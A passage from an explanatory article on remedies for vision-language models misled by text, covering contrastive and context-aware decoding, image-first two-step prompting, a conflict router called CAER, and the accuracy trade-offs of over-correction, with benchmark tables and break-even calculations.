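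Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, questioned whether the version with noise works as intended. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, a noisy picture made LLaVA-v1.5-7B answer "no" more often. Subtracting that score pushed the final answers towards "yes":

| POPE question set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, contrastive | Answered "yes", ordinary | Answered "yes", contrastive |
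|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | 87.1% | 88.6% | 39.2% | 46.4% |
| GQA, adversarial objects | 80.9% | 78.0% | 54.0% | 63.3% |

Half the correct answers are "yes". The shift toward "yes" therefore helped on the first set, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, and hurt on the second. Telling the model to answer "yes" whenever possible produced similar gains.

When models choose their words partly at random, Yin and colleagues found that nearly all the gains came from another part of the method, which discards words much less likely than the top choice. This removes many random errors. Their results concern yes-or-no questions and older models, so they do not rule out benefits elsewhere. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) reports consistent gains on two benchmarks from hiding the most prominent objects instead of adding noise. It would be worth checking whether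 a constant bias towards "yes" explains those gains too.

### The same correction for documents

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to language models that ignore a document they are given. Its method, *context-aware decoding*, compares the model's scores with and without the document and amplifies the difference. The method improved measures of factual accuracy in LLaMA's summaries by 14.3%.

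The second run adds a modest amount of computation when the document is long, because it leaves the document out. The formula in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) gives 13% more computation for a 1,000-token document, a 50-token question and a 100-token answer.

Amplifying the document's influence suits summaries, which should follow the document. It is riskier for factual questions, because it boosts false documents as much as true ones. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o already followed most false documents even when its memory was right, and amplification would probably make this worse.

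*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) describes a more selective method for VLMs, which intervenes only when an earlier layer strongly favors an answer that later layers drop. A late change of answer can also be a correction, so the method depends on distinguishing corrections from errors.

### Describing the image before reading the text

Another method is to give the model the image before any text that might mislead it. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) splits the task into two calls. In the first, the model describes the visual evidence using only the image and the question. In the second, it answers the question using that description and the accompanying text.

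They tested this on 499 pictures of unusual scenes, each with a false sentence that described what one would normally expect. Gemini wrote the sentences for the main test, and GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the pictures. The table compares giving everything at once with describing the image first:

| Model | Gemini's text, all at once | Gemini's text, image first | GPT-4o's text, all at once | GPT-4o's text, image first |
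|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 84.2% | 68.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 58.8% | 88.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 68.0% | 84.0% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 gains 76 points with the two-step method. With GPT-4o's sentences, its gain shrinks to 17 points, and the other three models do worse with the method. One possible reason is that even a false sentence can draw attention to the relevant part of the picture, so a description written without the sentence may leave out the detail needed for the answer.

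Withholding the text explains only part of the gain. When GPT-5.1 could see Gemini's text while writing its description, the two-step method still scored 63.7%. The prompt for the second call included an instruction to trust a confident description over conflicting text. That rule always favours the right source when every sentence is false, so these results do not show how much worse the method would do when the text is true and the description is wrong.

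### Checking an answer by removing the image

Software could also run each request twice, with and without the image, and warn the user if the image made no difference. It should compare the model's confidence as well as its answers. In the thousand-patient example, the model that used both sources gave the same diagnoses as the copier, so comparing answers alone would wrongly suggest that it ignored every X-ray. But only that model's confidence would change when it received the X-ray.

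If the model declines to answer without an image, the software has nothing to compare, which is also a problem for tests that remove the image. The model's confidence could also change because of a scanner marker or a chest drain in the image, so the check can detect that an image had no effect but can't show that the model used it well.

### The cost of over-correction

The main objection to many of these remedies is that they may discard useful context. *When Helpful Text Hurts* (2026) gave vision-language models accurate, irrelevant and misleading text alongside images. Accurate text consistently improved their answers compared with no text, so a remedy that taught them to ignore text would lose that benefit.

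Using both inputs equally is not a good goal either. In the thousand-patient example, following the note in half of the disagreements and the image reader in the other half gives 775 correct diagnoses, fewer than the 800 from always following the note. If only 70% of the notes are right, the same split gives 725, fewer than the 750 from always following the image reader.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CAER*, tried to avoid this problem by correcting a model only when its inputs conflict. They added a small network, the router, that estimates whether the text contradicts the image. The router then selects one of two learned prefixes, one for text that the image supports and one for text that it contradicts. Each prefix is a string of numbers that goes into the prompt and influences the answer.

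The researchers tested CAER on questions with a false premise about the picture and on ordinary questions about the same pictures. The last column, which we calculated, shows how common false premises must be before CAER improves overall accuracy:

| Model | False premise, before | False premise, with CAER | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, with CAER | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 22.4% | 82.5% | 69.7% | 58.3% | 16% |
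| Ministral-3-8B | 59.0% | 81.3% | 57.5% | 52.1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.4% | 81.3% | 72.5% | 59.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.4% | 81.2% | 74.3% | 55.9% | 50% |

The calculation is:

break-even share = loss on ordinary questions / (gain on false premises + loss on ordinary questions)

CAER lowers Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on ordinary questions by 18 points, about as much as it raises accuracy on questions with a false premise, though the paper describes the loss as slight. If 5% of users' questions had a false premise, CAER would lower that model's overall accuracy from about 74% to 57%. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to imperfect conflict labels, which can lead the router to choose the wrong prefix.

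Ordinary fine-tuning on the same task did better on both kinds of question for Qwen3.5-9B, with scores of 85.7% and 65.5%, but training took seven to eight times as long. It would break even on overall accuracy if 28% of questions had false premises. Prompting the model to check the question's premise gained only 5 points on false-premise questions and lost 1.4 on ordinary ones, so it would break even at 22%. If only 5% of questions had false premises, all three remedies would make Qwen3.5-9B less accurate overall, though a hospital might accept that if the errors they prevented were much more dangerous than the ones they caused.

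Developers need to test a remedy with reliable, irrelevant and misleading context, as well as with the image alone. *The Cost of Context* (2026) reports how many wrong answers its method corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. It also found that the best correction strength depends on the task, so developers may need to tune it on a small set of their own cases.

A model's score on the image alone limits what any remedy can achieve by making the model rely less on the text. If a remedy made GPT-5.5 ignore all text in the MC-CXR tests, misleading notes could no longer affect it, but it would be right only about 30% of the time.
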